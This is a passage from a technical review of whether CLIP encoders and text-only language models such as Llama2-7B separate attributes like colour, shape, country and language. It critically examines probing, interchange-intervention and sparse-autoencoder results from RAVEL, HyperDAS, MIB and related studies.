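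Abbasi and colleagues repeated the comparison on Shapes3D and on Sprites, a dataset of small cartoon characters. Neither dataset includes text, so they generated a caption for each image from its factor values. The text encoder again scored higher than the image encoder.

### Captions keep the factors apart

These captions make the comparison unfair. A caption generated from a list of factor values can use a separate word for each value, and the word "red" is the same whether the next word is "cube" or "sphere". In the picture, the same pixels show both the colour and the shape. A text encoder could therefore score well by preserving the separation already in the caption, whereas an image encoder has to extract it from the pixels.

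ImageNet-AO gives text a second advantage because its pictures, about three per combination, can differ in background, viewpoint and lighting, which the captions don't mention. A low image score can also mean that the vector lacks the information, rather than that it mixes the factors. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) tested how well CLIP matches attribute words to the right objects in a picture and found that CLIP did best on colour and worst on size and location.

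An untrained text encoder shows how much of the separation comes from the words alone. In *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) compared a trained CLIP text encoder with one whose weights were random. They encoded six strings that combined three colours with two objects, such as "a photo of a red car" and "a photo of a blue house", and plotted the vectors. If the vectors are additive, the six points form a prism with parallel edges, which they roughly did for both encoders. Only the trained encoder produced the regular pattern for "king, queen, man, woman, boy, girl" and for "rome, paris, berlin" with "italy, france, germany", where the strings have no words in common.

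Training therefore creates some structure that the spelling of the input does not supply. But this evidence comes from a few examples judged by eye, and unlike those examples, the captions of Abbasi and colleagues repeat words.

Trager and colleagues also measured additivity on the labels of two image datasets. MIT-States combines 115 adjectives with 245 nouns, and UT Zappos combines 16 attributes with 12 types of shoe. For each dataset, they found the closest additive arrangement and computed its average squared distance from the actual vectors. The last column gives the average squared distance between pairs of vectors, for scale.

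| Labels | Text encoder | Distance from additive arrangement | Distance between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-States | Trained | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| MIT-States | Untrained | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| UT Zappos | Trained | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| UT Zappos | Untrained | 0.10 | 0.14 |

On MIT-States, the distance from additivity is 29% of the distance between pairs for the trained encoder and 40% for the untrained one, so much of the additivity is present without training. The gap between the two encoders is larger on UT Zappos, but the untrained figures there are hard to reconcile with their definitions, under which the error of the best additive fit should not exceed about half the average squared distance between pairs.

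CLIP's text encoder can also use word order to match adjectives with nouns. *TIE* (2026) found that the strength of attention between an adjective and a noun in the encoder's first layer distinguished correct pairs from incorrect ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers removed the effect of the distance between the words, the AUC fell to 0.65, so most of the signal came from English adjectives usually standing next to their nouns.

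However, a trained text encoder does more than copy its input. Trager and colleagues found that additivity weakens when a combination has a meaning of its own. Phrases combining "black" or "green" with "car" or "bike" were close to additive, with an average squared error of 0.053. The error was 0.225 when the nouns were "friday" and "day", because one of the resulting phrases is "black friday".

### Additive vectors mean independent factors

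Trager and colleagues also proved what additive text vectors mean for CLIP's predictions. Suppose the vector for "red square" is a sum of a common part, a part for red and a part for square. Its dot product with an image vector is then also a sum, and the exponential in CLIP's formula turns the sum into a product:

```
exp( t(red square) · v )  =  exp( t₀ · v ) × exp( a(red) · v ) × exp( b(square) · v )
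```

Take an image for which the colour part favours red over blue by 3 to 1 and the shape part favours square over circle by 4 to 1. The four captions then have weights in these proportions:

| | Square | Circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Blue | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 16 | 4 | 20 |

The probability of red is 15/20 = 0.75, the probability of square is 16/20 = 0.8, and the probability of "red square" is 12/20 = 0.6, which is the product of the other two. Colour and shape are conditionally independent given the image, meaning that once the image is known, learning the shape does not change the probabilities of the colours.

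Conversely, if the factors are conditionally independent given every image, and the image vectors span the space, then the text vectors must be additive. A condition that looks weaker is also enough: the ranking of the colours must not depend on the shape, and vice versa, for image vectors in every direction. This helps to explain why training might produce additive vectors, since in most pictures one can judge the colour of an object without first deciding what the object is.

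The theorem is about the model's probabilities for a given image, so colour and shape don't have to be independent in the world. The text vectors can be additive even if apples are red more often than cars are.

Trager and colleagues tested whether additive vectors could replace CLIP's original caption vectors. On MIT-States, they averaged the vectors of all captions containing a given adjective or noun, which reduced 28,175 vectors to 360. The share of images that CLIP labelled with both the right adjective and the right noun rose from 7.7% to 11.5%. On UT Zappos, that share fell from 12.4% to 10.8%. Forcing the vectors to be additive therefore removes little of the information CLIP uses for this task.

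### Does language pass its structure to vision?

Abbasi and colleagues propose that the separation starts in the text encoder and spreads to the image encoder. They reason that text representations separate easily because language is made of discrete words, and that contrastive training then forces the image vectors to match the text vectors.

Their argument treats each vector as having two parts. Let y₁ and y₂ be the parts of the text vector for the object and the attribute, and x₁ and x₂ the corresponding parts of the image vector. They assume that y₁ and y₂ are independent. Earlier work had linked contrastive training to maximizing the mutual information between the two vectors, which one can split into two terms:

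```
I(x; y)  =  E[ KL( p(x₁|x₂,y) ‖ p(x₁|x₂) ) ]  +  E[ KL( p(x₂|y) ‖ p(x₂) ) ]
```

The second term is large only if x₂ depends on the text. Abbasi and colleagues argue that if x₂ depended on both the object and the attribute, x₁ would have less to add and the first term would shrink. So x₂ should depend mostly on the attribute and x₁ mostly on the object. Since the object and attribute are independent in the text, x₁ and x₂ should become independent too.

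The argument does not work as a proof, because an image encoder can mix the factors without losing any mutual information. Let the object be a square or a circle and the attribute red or blue, with all four combinations equally likely. If x₁ gives the shape and x₂ the colour, each term is 1 bit and the total is 2 bits. Now let x₁ still give the shape, but let x₂ have one value for red squares and blue circles and another for blue squares and red circles. x₂ now depends on both factors, but x₁ and x₂ together still determine both the shape and the colour, and each term is still 1 bit.

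CLIP's actual loss supports the idea somewhat better than mutual information does. It compares vectors by their dot product, so an image's vector has to point in a similar direction to its caption's vector. If the text vectors are arranged additively, the image vectors may well become arranged similarly as a result. But the loss cannot favour axis-aligned separation, because applying the same rotation to all the vectors of both encoders changes no dot product.

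The argument also assumes that object and attribute are independent in the text vector. This presupposes that the text is already separated, when the argument is meant to explain how that separation spreads to images. Real captions also violate the assumption, since "ripe" appears with "banana" far more often than with "truck". Finally, the argument doesn't show that the structure spreads from text to images rather than the reverse. Mutual information is symmetric, so the same steps would show that separated images impose their structure on text.

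To investigate which encoder influences the other, Abbasi and colleagues trained a CLIP model from scratch on CC3M, a dataset of about three million captioned images, and computed Z-diff after every pass through the data. The text encoder scored high early in training, and they take this as a sign that text drives the separation in images. But the encoder that Trager and colleagues tested was already partly additive before training on strings with repeated words, so we would expect an early high score even if the text encoder had no influence on the image encoder.

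Image encoders trained without captions offer a better check. Uselis and colleagues found partial additive factorization in DINO as well as in CLIP and SigLIP, so it does not require captions, though they may still help. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) made 300,000 images by pasting objects onto unrelated backgrounds. They then measured the cosine between each combined image's vector and the sum of the vectors for the object and background encoded separately. The average cosines below are for encoders of similar design.

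| Image encoder | Trained with captions? | Additivity of object and background |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | Yes | 0.91 |
| CLIP | Yes | 0.82 |
| Classifier trained on ImageNet-21K | No | 0.75 |
| MAE | No | 0.73 |
| DINOv2 | No | 0.66 |

The two encoders trained with captions have the highest cosines, as Abbasi and colleagues' proposal predicts. But the models also differ in their training images and objectives, and this cosine is higher for any encoder whose vectors all point in similar directions.

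### Separation and new combinations

Abbasi and colleagues conclude that separation is crucial to compositional generalization in CLIP. Across models, both encoders' separation scores rise with accuracy on ImageNet-AO. But an appendix shows that the separation scores on ImageNet-AO also correlate strongly (0.76 to 0.84) with accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Ordinary ImageNet doesn't test new combinations, so larger and better-trained models may simply do better on everything. On Shapes3D and dSprites, the correlations were only 0.22 and 0.24 for Z-diff, but 0.62 or more for the other scores.

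Abbasi and colleagues ran two further experiments on individual coordinates of the image vector, using Shapes3D. In the first, they listed the 100 most important coordinates for each factor and counted how many the factors had in common. In the second, they took two pictures that differed only in the object's colour and swapped the coordinates most important for colour between the two vectors until CLIP matched the altered vector to a caption with the new colour.

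| Training data | Image encoder | Accuracy on ImageNet-AO | Coordinates in common | Swaps to change the colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION | ViT-L/14 | 64.6% | 2 | 40 |
| LAION | ViT-B/16 | 61.6% | 5 | 60 |
| LAION | ViT-B/32 | 61.1% | 7 | 90 |
| OpenAI | ViT-L/14 | 52.3% | 3 | 5 |
| OpenAI | ViT-B/16 | 49.2% | 4 | 10 |
| OpenAI | ViT-B/32 | 47.1% | 6 | 30 |
| CC | ResNet-50 | 26.6% | 15 | 200 |
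| YFCC | ResNet-50 | 12.2% | 21 | 250 |

They report that more accurate models need fewer swaps. This is true within the LAION models and within the OpenAI models, but not across the two groups. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 needs 5 swaps and LAION's needs 40, although LAION's is 12 percentage points more accurate. Every OpenAI model in the table needs fewer swaps than every LAION model. Among the six ViT models, more accurate models tend to need more swaps, with a rank correlation of +0.54. The reported trend appears to hold overall only because of the two ResNet models, which are much weaker.

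The swap test is also closer to a measure of completeness, because the number of swaps shows how many coordinates hold the colour. It doesn't measure mixing, because the two pictures differ only in colour, so swapping coordinates cannot replace the shape or the background with a different one, however mixed the coordinates are.

The count of common coordinates follows the claimed trend more closely, but it is biased towards the larger models. ViT-L/14 has 768 coordinates and the ViT-B models have 512, so two random lists of 100 coordinates would share about 13 in ViT-L/14 and about 20 in the ViT-B models.

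A retrieval test that does not depend on the axes supports the claim better. Abbasi and colleagues added the text vector of an adjective, such as "striped", to the vector of a picture and looked for the nearest picture in the dataset. The result counted as correct if it showed the same object with the new attribute. Success rates were 36% for a model trained on DataComp, 27% for one trained on LAION, 22% for OpenAI's model and about 9% for two smaller models. This ranking roughly matches the models' ranking by accuracy on new combinations.

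The training images may explain part of both results. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on controlled mixtures of photographs, sketches, clip art and other styles, then tested them on sketches of objects they had seen only in other styles. Accuracy was 19.5% after training almost entirely on photographs and 28.1% after training on many styles, including sketches of other objects. A model that had also trained on sketches of the tested objects reached 44.3%. Ordinary classifiers, which learn from labels instead of captions, also improved with more varied images but remained less accurate than CLIP. A more varied dataset could thus raise a model's accuracy on new combinations whether or not its text encoder separates the factors.

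### A bag of words only between the encoders

Each picture in ImageNet-AO has one main object, so the dataset cannot test whether a model attaches each attribute to the right object. Earlier studies found that CLIP often fails at this. It treats "an orange square and a blue triangle" much like "a blue square and an orange triangle", as if word order did not matter.

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, asked whether CLIP's encoders lose the information about which attribute belongs to which object, or keep it in forms that don't match between the two encoders. They first had CLIP choose between the correct caption and one with the attributes swapped. They then trained linear probes on each encoder separately, each predicting the attribute of one object, such as the colour of the cube, and tested them on combinations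 missing from the training data.

| Dataset | Choosing the caption (chance 0.50) | Probe on image vectors | Probe on text vectors | Chance for the probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 0.56 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| PUG:SPAR | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| PUG:SPARE | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

Both encoders therefore store which attribute belongs to which object, and a linear probe can read this for new combinations. This is good evidence of accessible factors in both images and text, but the text result is weaker than it looks. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders only to recognise which attributes were present, without linking them to objects. Probes on these bag-of-words encoders still reached 0.85 for text and 0.66 for images, so the perfect text score should be compared with 0.85 rather than 0.12.

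Text's advantage grew as the researchers added objects to the scene. Text probes stayed above 0.8, while image probes fell from about 0.9 with two objects to about 0.6 with many. Koishigarina and colleagues suggest that a caption keeps objects distinct by using separate tokens, while an image encoder has to disentangle overlapping pixels. If so, text again benefits from the form of its input.

Both encoders store the information but fail to match it. Their probes point in very different directions, with cosines of 0.09 to 0.20. Koishigarina and colleagues left both encoders unchanged and trained a single matrix to transform the text vectors. On CLEVR, this raised test accuracy at choosing the right caption from 0.58 to 0.95, and the cosine between the probes from 0.20 to 0.75. The need for this correction shows that contrastive training doesn't copy the whole arrangement of the text vectors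 into the image encoder, but at most the part that training rewards.

A batch of ordinary captions rarely contains two that differ only in which object has which colour, so aligning this information would do little to reduce the loss. *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens* (2025) proves that a text encoder can be optimal for the contrastive objective and still be insensitive to certain changes in wording. Aligning the information may also make CLIP worse in other ways. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) proves that no arrangement of CLIP's vectors can satisfy a set of natural requirements on their similarities and also distinguish which object has which colour. Koishigarina and colleagues' correction slightly lowered accuracy on pictures of single objects.

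The result also shows that additivity is desirable only with the right factors. If a caption's vector were the sum of one vector per word, the original and swapped captions would have identical vectors, because they contain the same words. For the vectors to differ, the factors have to be "the colour of the square" and "the colour of the triangle", which the probes decode.

### Why this does not settle the question for text-only models

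CLIP's text encoder learns from images as well as words, while a text-only model has to learn what "red" means from the surrounding words. CLIP's loss rewards whatever helps to identify a picture, and colour, material and kind of object are among the most useful properties. If CLIP's text encoder separates colour from shape, the cause could be the language, the images or the contrastive loss, and the scores don't show which. The tests also cover mainly visible properties, so they don't measure how a text encoder handles tense or negation, which photographs seldom show.

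Zaazou and Thomas report that the text encoders of CLIP-type models behave more like Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, than like BERT, which learned from text alone and whose vector for a word changes with context. A text-only transformer may therefore show less additivity than CLIP does.

Adding images does not always change a text model much, though. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) compared language models with versions later aligned with vision. Their internal representations were very similar, and the aligned versions had no more visual structure. These models generate text and learned language first, while CLIP's two encoders usually learn together from the start, so findings about one kind of model can't be assumed to hold for the other.

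The theorem of Trager and colleagues is easier to extend to language models. They note that much of their reasoning applies to these models, which also predict words from the dot product of a vector for the context and a vector for each possible next word. The independence would have to hold given the preceding text instead of an image, and that needs to be tested separately.

A newer design could at least separate the influence of text from that of images. *Language-Image Alignment with Fixed Text Encoders* (2025) keeps a text encoder based on a large language model fixed and trains only the image encoder to match it. Any separation in the text vectors must therefore predate the image training. Researchers could train image encoders on the same images with different fixed text encoders, then check whether better-separated text vectors lead to better-separated image vectors. They would need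 to choose the text encoders carefully, because unmodified language models generally performed poorly in this role and the method relies on ones fine-tuned to produce text embeddings.

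## Attributes of cities and objects inside a language model

The CLIP results leave open whether a model needs images to separate attributes such as colour and size. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama2-7B, a 32-layer language model from Meta that learned from text alone. Its benchmark ("Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models") tests whether an intervention can change, say, the continent that the model assigns to Paris without changing the language it assigns. The probes on CLIP showed that its encoders contain certain information. An intervention also shows whether the model uses such information to produce its answers.

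### Five kinds of entity

| Entity type | Entities | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | field, award year, birth year, country of birth, gender |
| Verb | 986 | definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person singular |
| Physical object | 563 | category, colour, size, texture |
| Occupation | 799 | duty, industry, work location, gender bias |

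Each attribute is a factor, and each entity is one combination of factor values. Some factors have few values, such as texture (hard or soft) and size (one of four units, from millimetres to kilometres). Others have many, such as country, with 158 values, and the past tense of a verb, with 986, one for every verb. Unlike dSprites, the data cannot contain every combination, because Paris is always in France and a city's country usually determines its continent.

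The prompts ask for one attribute at a time, as in "Paris is in the continent of". Huang and colleagues kept 2,800 entities, along with the prompts that Llama2-7B answered most reliably, and its accuracy on these was 94% to 97%. They then ran two kinds of test, one with new entities in familiar prompts and one with familiar entities in new prompts.

### Replacing part of Paris with part of Tokyo

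At every layer, Llama2-7B has a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token. Huang and colleagues changed the vector at the last token of the entity's name, where the model has processed the whole name. To test a candidate for the "continent" part of that vector, they proceed as follows:

1. They run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the vector for Tokyo at a chosen layer.
2. They run it on "Paris is in the continent of". At the same layer, they replace the candidate part of the vector for Paris with the same part of the vector for Tokyo.
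3. The remaining layers run as usual. If the model's answer changes from "Europe" to "Asia", the candidate part carries the continent.
4. They make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak". If the answer is still "French", the replacement has left the language alone. If it is "Japanese", the candidate part carries the language too.

This is an interchange intervention. The new values come from a real input, so they are values the model can produce for that part of the vector.

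If the candidate part is a subspace, the new vector is

```
new vector  =  p + Rᵀ( R t − R p )
```

where p is the vector for Paris, t is the vector for Tokyo, and the rows of R are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. Take a vector with only two coordinates, with p = (5, 0) and t = (1, 8), and suppose that the continent has the direction (0.6, 0.8). Paris has a value of 3 along this direction and Tokyo has 7. The intervention adds the difference, 4, along the direction, which gives (7.4, 3.2). The value along the continent direction is now 7, as for Tokyo. At right angles to it, along (−0.8, 0.6), the value is still −4, as for Paris. Both coordinates have changed, but only one property has.

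Three scores summarise many such interventions:

- **Cause** is the percentage of prompts about the target attribute for which the answer changes to the other entity's value.
- **Iso**, for isolation, is the percentage of prompts about the other attributes for which the answer stays the same, averaged over those attributes.
- **Disentangle** is the average of Cause and Iso.

Only a score above 50 indicates separation. An intervention with no effect has an Iso close to 100 and a Cause close to 0, so it scores about 50. An intervention that carried over every attribute would also score about 50, with the two values reversed.

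### How the methods choose what to replace

The baseline replaces the whole vector. The other methods look for a smaller part:

- **Principal component analysis** finds perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most.
- **A linear adversarial probe** finds a subspace whose removal stops a linear classifier from predicting the attribute.
- **Differential binary masking** learns which of the 4,096 coordinates to replace. It cannot rotate the vector, so it works best if each attribute has its own coordinates.
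- **Distributed alignment search**, which Lepori and colleagues also used on vision transformers, learns a set of directions. Training adjusts them until the replacement produces the other entity's value.
- **Sparse autoencoders** rewrite the vector as a larger set of features, most of which are zero.

The basic forms of masking and distributed alignment search reward only a change in the target attribute. Huang and colleagues added multi-task versions that also reward unchanged answers about the other attributes, so they train directly for both parts of the Disentangle score.

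### Sparse autoencoders

The motivation for sparse autoencoders is that a single coordinate of a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers hope that each of the new features will have only one meaning. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic form, for a vector x and its features f:

```
f   =  ReLU( W_E x + b_E )
x̂   =  W_D f + b_D
loss  =  ‖x − x̂‖²  +  λ · ( sum of the features )
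```

The first line is the encoder. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so each feature is either zero or positive. The second line is the decoder, which approximates x as a weighted sum of directions, one for each feature. The loss penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and the total size of the features. A higher λ leaves fewer features active. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b without using any labels for the features.

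Huang and colleagues expanded the original vector's 4,096 coordinates into 16,384 features. For each entity type, they trained this expansion on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences that mention one of the entities. If training succeeds, each concept has its own feature and its own direction in the original vector. The method therefore requires only subspace separation in the model itself.

Editing an attribute requires knowing which features belong to it. Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the features, with a penalty that limits how many it uses, and then replaced the features it used. They selected principal components in the same way. Decoding the edited features gives the model a new vector, but this vector includes any reconstruction error, which can also change the model's answers.

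Sparsity can also work against separation. Karvonen and colleagues describe a problem called feature absorption, which arises when one concept implies another, as being in India implies being in Asia. If the vector for Mumbai contains perpendicular "India" and "Asia" directions, each with strength 1, two separate features would add 2 to the sparsity penalty. A single feature that points halfway between the directions can rebuild the same vector with a strength of √2, which adds only about 1.41. Training therefore favours an "India" feature that includes Asia, plus an "Asia" feature that stays off for Indian cities. Copying the "Asia" feature from Mumbai to Paris would then transfer nothing.

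### Scores for Llama2-7B

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal component analysis | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Linear adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Masking | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Masking, multi-task | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Distributed alignment search | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Distributed alignment search, multi-task | 60.1 | 65.6 |

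These are Disentangle scores, averaged over the attributes of each entity type and then over the five types. The best method scores clearly above 50, so Llama2-7B does separate some attributes, but the method gets only a fifth to a third of the way from 50 to 100. Huang and colleagues report a single run per method, without the spread over random seeds.

The sparse autoencoders did no better than an intervention with no effect. For the language of a new city, their best setting scored 91.8 on Iso but only 5.0 on Cause, so it changed almost nothing. Huang and colleagues connect this to Locatello and colleagues' finding that separate factors are hard to learn without supervision. But supervised methods found more separation in the same vectors, so the autoencoders' poor score does not show that the model mixes the attributes.

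The table also compares axis-aligned separation with subspace separation. The two multi-task methods have the same goal, but masking selects existing coordinates, while distributed alignment search can use any directions. Distributed alignment search scored 6.4 points higher on new entities and 11.7 points higher on new prompts. Part of the gap may be due to learned directions having many more adjustable parameters than a mask. Still, the gap is what one would expect if the model stores attributes in subspaces that don't line up with coordinates.

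These subspaces appear to be larger than those in image encoders, where Uselis and colleagues needed at most four dimensions for ordered factors such as size. The multi-task search reached high scores with about 160 of the 4,096 dimensions (4%), and for most attributes 512 or 2,048 dimensions worked better. The comparison is rough because Huang and colleagues tried no subspace smaller than 32 dimensions and chose the size that scored best, whereas Uselis and colleagues counted the dimensions that explain 95% of the variation between factor values. Many attributes in RAVEL also have far more values than the factors in the image datasets.

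### Which attributes come apart

For new cities, the two versions of distributed alignment search show how much isolation costs:

| Attribute | Cause, basic | Iso, basic | Cause, multi-task | Iso, multi-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86.4 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 92.1 |
| Country | 83.8 | 30.1 | 65.6 | 82.7 |
| Language | 74.0 | 36.3 | 51.7 | 86.4 |
| Latitude | 63.2 | 52.7 | 47.6 | 91.4 |
| Longitude | 56.6 | 50.3 | 46.0 | 93.1 |
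| Time zone | 74.0 | 71.0 | 62.4 | 92.9 |

The basic version changed a city's country 84% of the time, but it usually changed other attributes too. The multi-task version left other attributes unchanged more often, raising the isolation score to 83%, but its score for changing the intended attribute (Cause) fell by 18 points.

Even the multi-task version could not separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. Changing one attribute in either pair tended to change the other. The multi-task version could, however, separate language from continent. The high Iso scores for latitude and longitude are misleading because Iso averages over the five other attributes. If an intervention on latitude left four attributes completely intact but preserved longitude only 57% of the time, Iso would still be 91.4.

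Huang and colleagues found the same difficult pairs with all five supervised methods, which suggests that the mixing is in the model rather than in one method's way of searching. Country and language may be mixed because knowing the country is usually enough to name the language. The failure to separate latitude and longitude is more interesting, because Huang and colleagues chose them as the least correlated of the pairs they discuss. Both are numbers, so the model may store them together as a position.

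Separation also depends on the layer. For the country of a new city, subspaces from the earliest layers did not work at all. From layer 8 onwards, the intervention often changed the country. Iso was only about 0.5 at first but rose to 0.8 by layer 16, where the Disentangle score was highest. In the vision transformers studied by Lepori and colleagues, however, interventions worked only in the early layers. Their task was to compare two visible objects, not to recall facts about a name.

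Verbs were the weakest case. With new verbs, the multi-task search scored 49.5 overall and changed the past tense only 1.2% of the time. This is weak evidence about grammatical tense as a factor, because the attribute is the spelling of a particular past form, such as "escaped". The intervention would have to give one verb another verb's past form while keeping the first verb's meaning and pronunciation. Since no past form recurs across verbs, there is no general pattern to learn.

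### Category, colour, size and texture

Physical objects are the closest match to the image experiments because their attributes resemble those of rendered scenes. The table gives the results of multi-task distributed alignment search. The last column shows how often a linear probe on layer 7 correctly predicted the attribute of an object absent from its training data. Huang and colleagues also intervened on layer 7 for objects.

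| Attribute | Cause, new objects | Iso, new objects | Cause, new prompts | Iso, new prompts | Probe accuracy, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category | 49.8 | 85.1 | 73.0 | 84.8 | 90% |
| Colour | 19.8 | 87.0 | 61.5 | 83.1 | 49% |
| Size | 19.5 | 88.5 | 46.0 | 87.8 | 86% |
| Texture | 46.5 | 91.5 | 65.0 | 86.3 | 75% |
| Average | 33.9 | 88.0 | 61.4 | 85.5 | 75% |

With familiar objects and new prompts, the average Disentangle score was 73.4, the highest of the five entity types. The intervention changed an object's colour 61.5% of the time and left the other attributes unchanged 83.1% of the time. This is good evidence that a model that has never processed images represents colour, size and texture partly separately.

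With new objects the score fell to 60.9, mostly because Cause fell. The intervention transferred a new object's colour or size only about a fifth of the time. This makes the high Iso scores less informative, because an intervention that rarely changes its target will rarely change anything else. One explanation is that there were too few training objects. The Llama2-7B version of the benchmark uses 200 of its 400 objects for training, and a subspace with hundreds of dimensions can fit the peculiarities of that many objects.

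Reading an attribute is weaker evidence than changing it, as the results for size show. A probe could read the size of 86% of new objects, but the intervention changed it in only 19.5% of cases. Either the model does not use the information that the probe reads, or the search failed to find the directions that the model uses. There could be a similar gap in CLIP's text encoder, where Koishigarina and colleagues' probes were nearly perfect.

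These attributes also differ from the factors in a picture. When a RAVEL prompt is about the usual colour of an apple, the model answers from its knowledge of apples. In a picture, or in the caption "a blue apple", the colour belongs to one particular apple and can vary freely. RAVEL therefore shows how the model stores typical properties of objects, but does not test whether it can represent new combinations of colour and shape.

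### A hypernetwork that looks for the attribute

*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a second network, called a hypernetwork, to choose where to intervene. The hypernetwork receives a description such as "the country of a city" together with the language model's internal vectors, then selects the tokens to change and a 128-dimensional subspace. The earlier method always used the last token of the name. Sun and colleagues applied both methods to Llama3-8B, a newer model, and report the best result from layers 10 to 15.

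They also trained a symmetric version, which treats the two prompts alike. If a vector stores a city's country at a particular token, reading the country and replacing it should involve the same place. The symmetric version encourages this, while the asymmetric version may read from one token and write to another.

| Entity type | Multi-task search | HyperDAS, asymmetric | HyperDAS, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
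| City | 66.9 | 82.4 | 83.9 |
| Nobel laureate | 74.8 | 75.3 | 73.8 |
| Occupation | 69.4 | 74.8 | 68.1 |
| Physical object | 91.5 | 95.0 | 96.2 |
| Verb | 77.0 | 96.0 | 62.6 |
| Average | 76.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |

The entries for each entity type are averages of the published Cause and Iso scores. The overall gain of nearly nine points disappears with the symmetric version, mainly because of verbs, but that version did at least as well on cities and physical objects. The better separation for those two types therefore does not depend on reading and writing at different tokens.

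For physical objects, even the older method reached a Cause of 85.0 and an Iso of 97.9 on Llama3-8B, far above its scores on Llama2-7B. The newer model may separate the attributes better, or layer 7 may have been a poor choice in the original experiment. Either way, the low 2024 scores probably understate how well a text-only model can separate category, colour, size and texture.

The hypernetwork still selected nearly the same subspace for latitude and longitude. Very different methods have now failed to separate this pair in two models.

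A powerful search can also produce separation that the model does not have. Sun and colleagues found that when they let the hypernetwork blend vectors from many tokens, it scored about 94% but its choices made no sense, and it failed completely when they restricted it to pairing single tokens. They describe the blended intervention as closer to steering the model than to interpreting it. They also had to hide part of the prompt from the hypernetwork. Otherwise it could have detected which attribute the prompt was about and intervened only when the answer was supposed to change, which would give high Cause and Iso scores without finding a separate subspace.

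### Later tests of sparse autoencoders

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) included RAVEL's cities, with three attributes, in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that explain how language models work internally. Half of their test prompts require the answer to change and half require it to stay the same, so an intervention with no effect again scores about 50 or slightly more. They used the same learned mask to select either ordinary coordinates or the features of published sparse autoencoders. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer, first for Gemma-2 2B and then for Llama-3.1 8B.

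| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 85 / 83 | 67 / 64 | 70 / 70 |
| Mask over coordinates | 71 / 80 | 65 / 59 | 58 / 64 |
| Mask over sparse autoencoder features | 72 / 72 | 56 / 57 | 59 / 57 |
| Whole vector | 62 / 62 | 57 / 53 | 56 / 57 |

Learned directions again did best, and continent was again easier to separate than country or language. The sparse autoencoders did no better overall than the model's own coordinates. Both used the same selection method here, whereas the autoencoders' low scores in 2024 could have been due to the classifier that selected the features.

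Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 sparse autoencoders of seven designs and tested them on RAVEL's cities and Nobel laureates, among other tasks. The Matryoshka autoencoder did best at the usual levels of sparsity. It learns broad and narrow concepts at the same time, which makes it less prone to absorption. A supervised method that combined learned directions with a mask scored 0.87, which serves as an upper reference point. This score covers only six attributes, such as continent and gender, and leaves out hard ones such as latitude and birth year.

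Sparser features were not better separated. RAVEL scores were highest with more than 400 active features per token, although researchers usually prefer 20 to 200 because people find those features easier to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that strong sparsity, though meant to separate concepts, forces several of them into one feature.

Absorption is probably not the only obstacle. *C²R* (2026) adds a training term that reduces both absorption and feature splitting, in which one concept breaks into several narrower features. The score on RAVEL was about the same with and without the term.

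### Does the language subspace contain the language?

An average score can hide the fact that an intervention works for only some cities. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, looked for such cases by testing pairs of cities in both directions. They used the multi-task search to find a "language" subspace in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 14.3% of interventions on held-out data gave the right result. They then looked for groups of cities where almost every replacement worked. One group consisted mostly of English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking ones, and accuracy was about 98% in each. Interventions between cities with different languages mostly failed.

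Li and colleagues conclude that the method had isolated the attribute only by collapsing it into a few coarse clusters. Their evidence also fits the simpler explanation that the intervention had no effect. If two cities have the same language, replacing one city's language with the other's should change nothing, so an intervention with no effect would pass. The 98% is therefore weak evidence that the subspace represents even English and Spanish. The result is consistent with the 70% that Mueller and colleagues report for language in the same model, because an unchanged answer passes half of their tests.

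The form of the question also matters. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) compares the model's preferences over one list of all the country, continent and language values for cities. For prompts about the continent, the correct continent came first only 43.8% of the time. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) examined facts such as a country's official language in several formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. For each fact and format, they searched for a small set of model components necessary for the answer.

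In OLMo-2-7B, switching off the components for one format reduced accuracy on that fact and format by 29% to 89%, but reduced accuracy on the same fact in other formats by at most 8%. The model therefore uses partly different components for the same fact when the format of the question changes. RAVEL's prompts, including its new ones, are mostly sentences and data records for the model to complete. A subspace that controls a city's language in these prompts may not control it in a multiple-choice question. This remains a hypothesis because Elhelo and colleagues studied components of the network rather than subspaces of a vector.

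### Separation and the cost of unlearning

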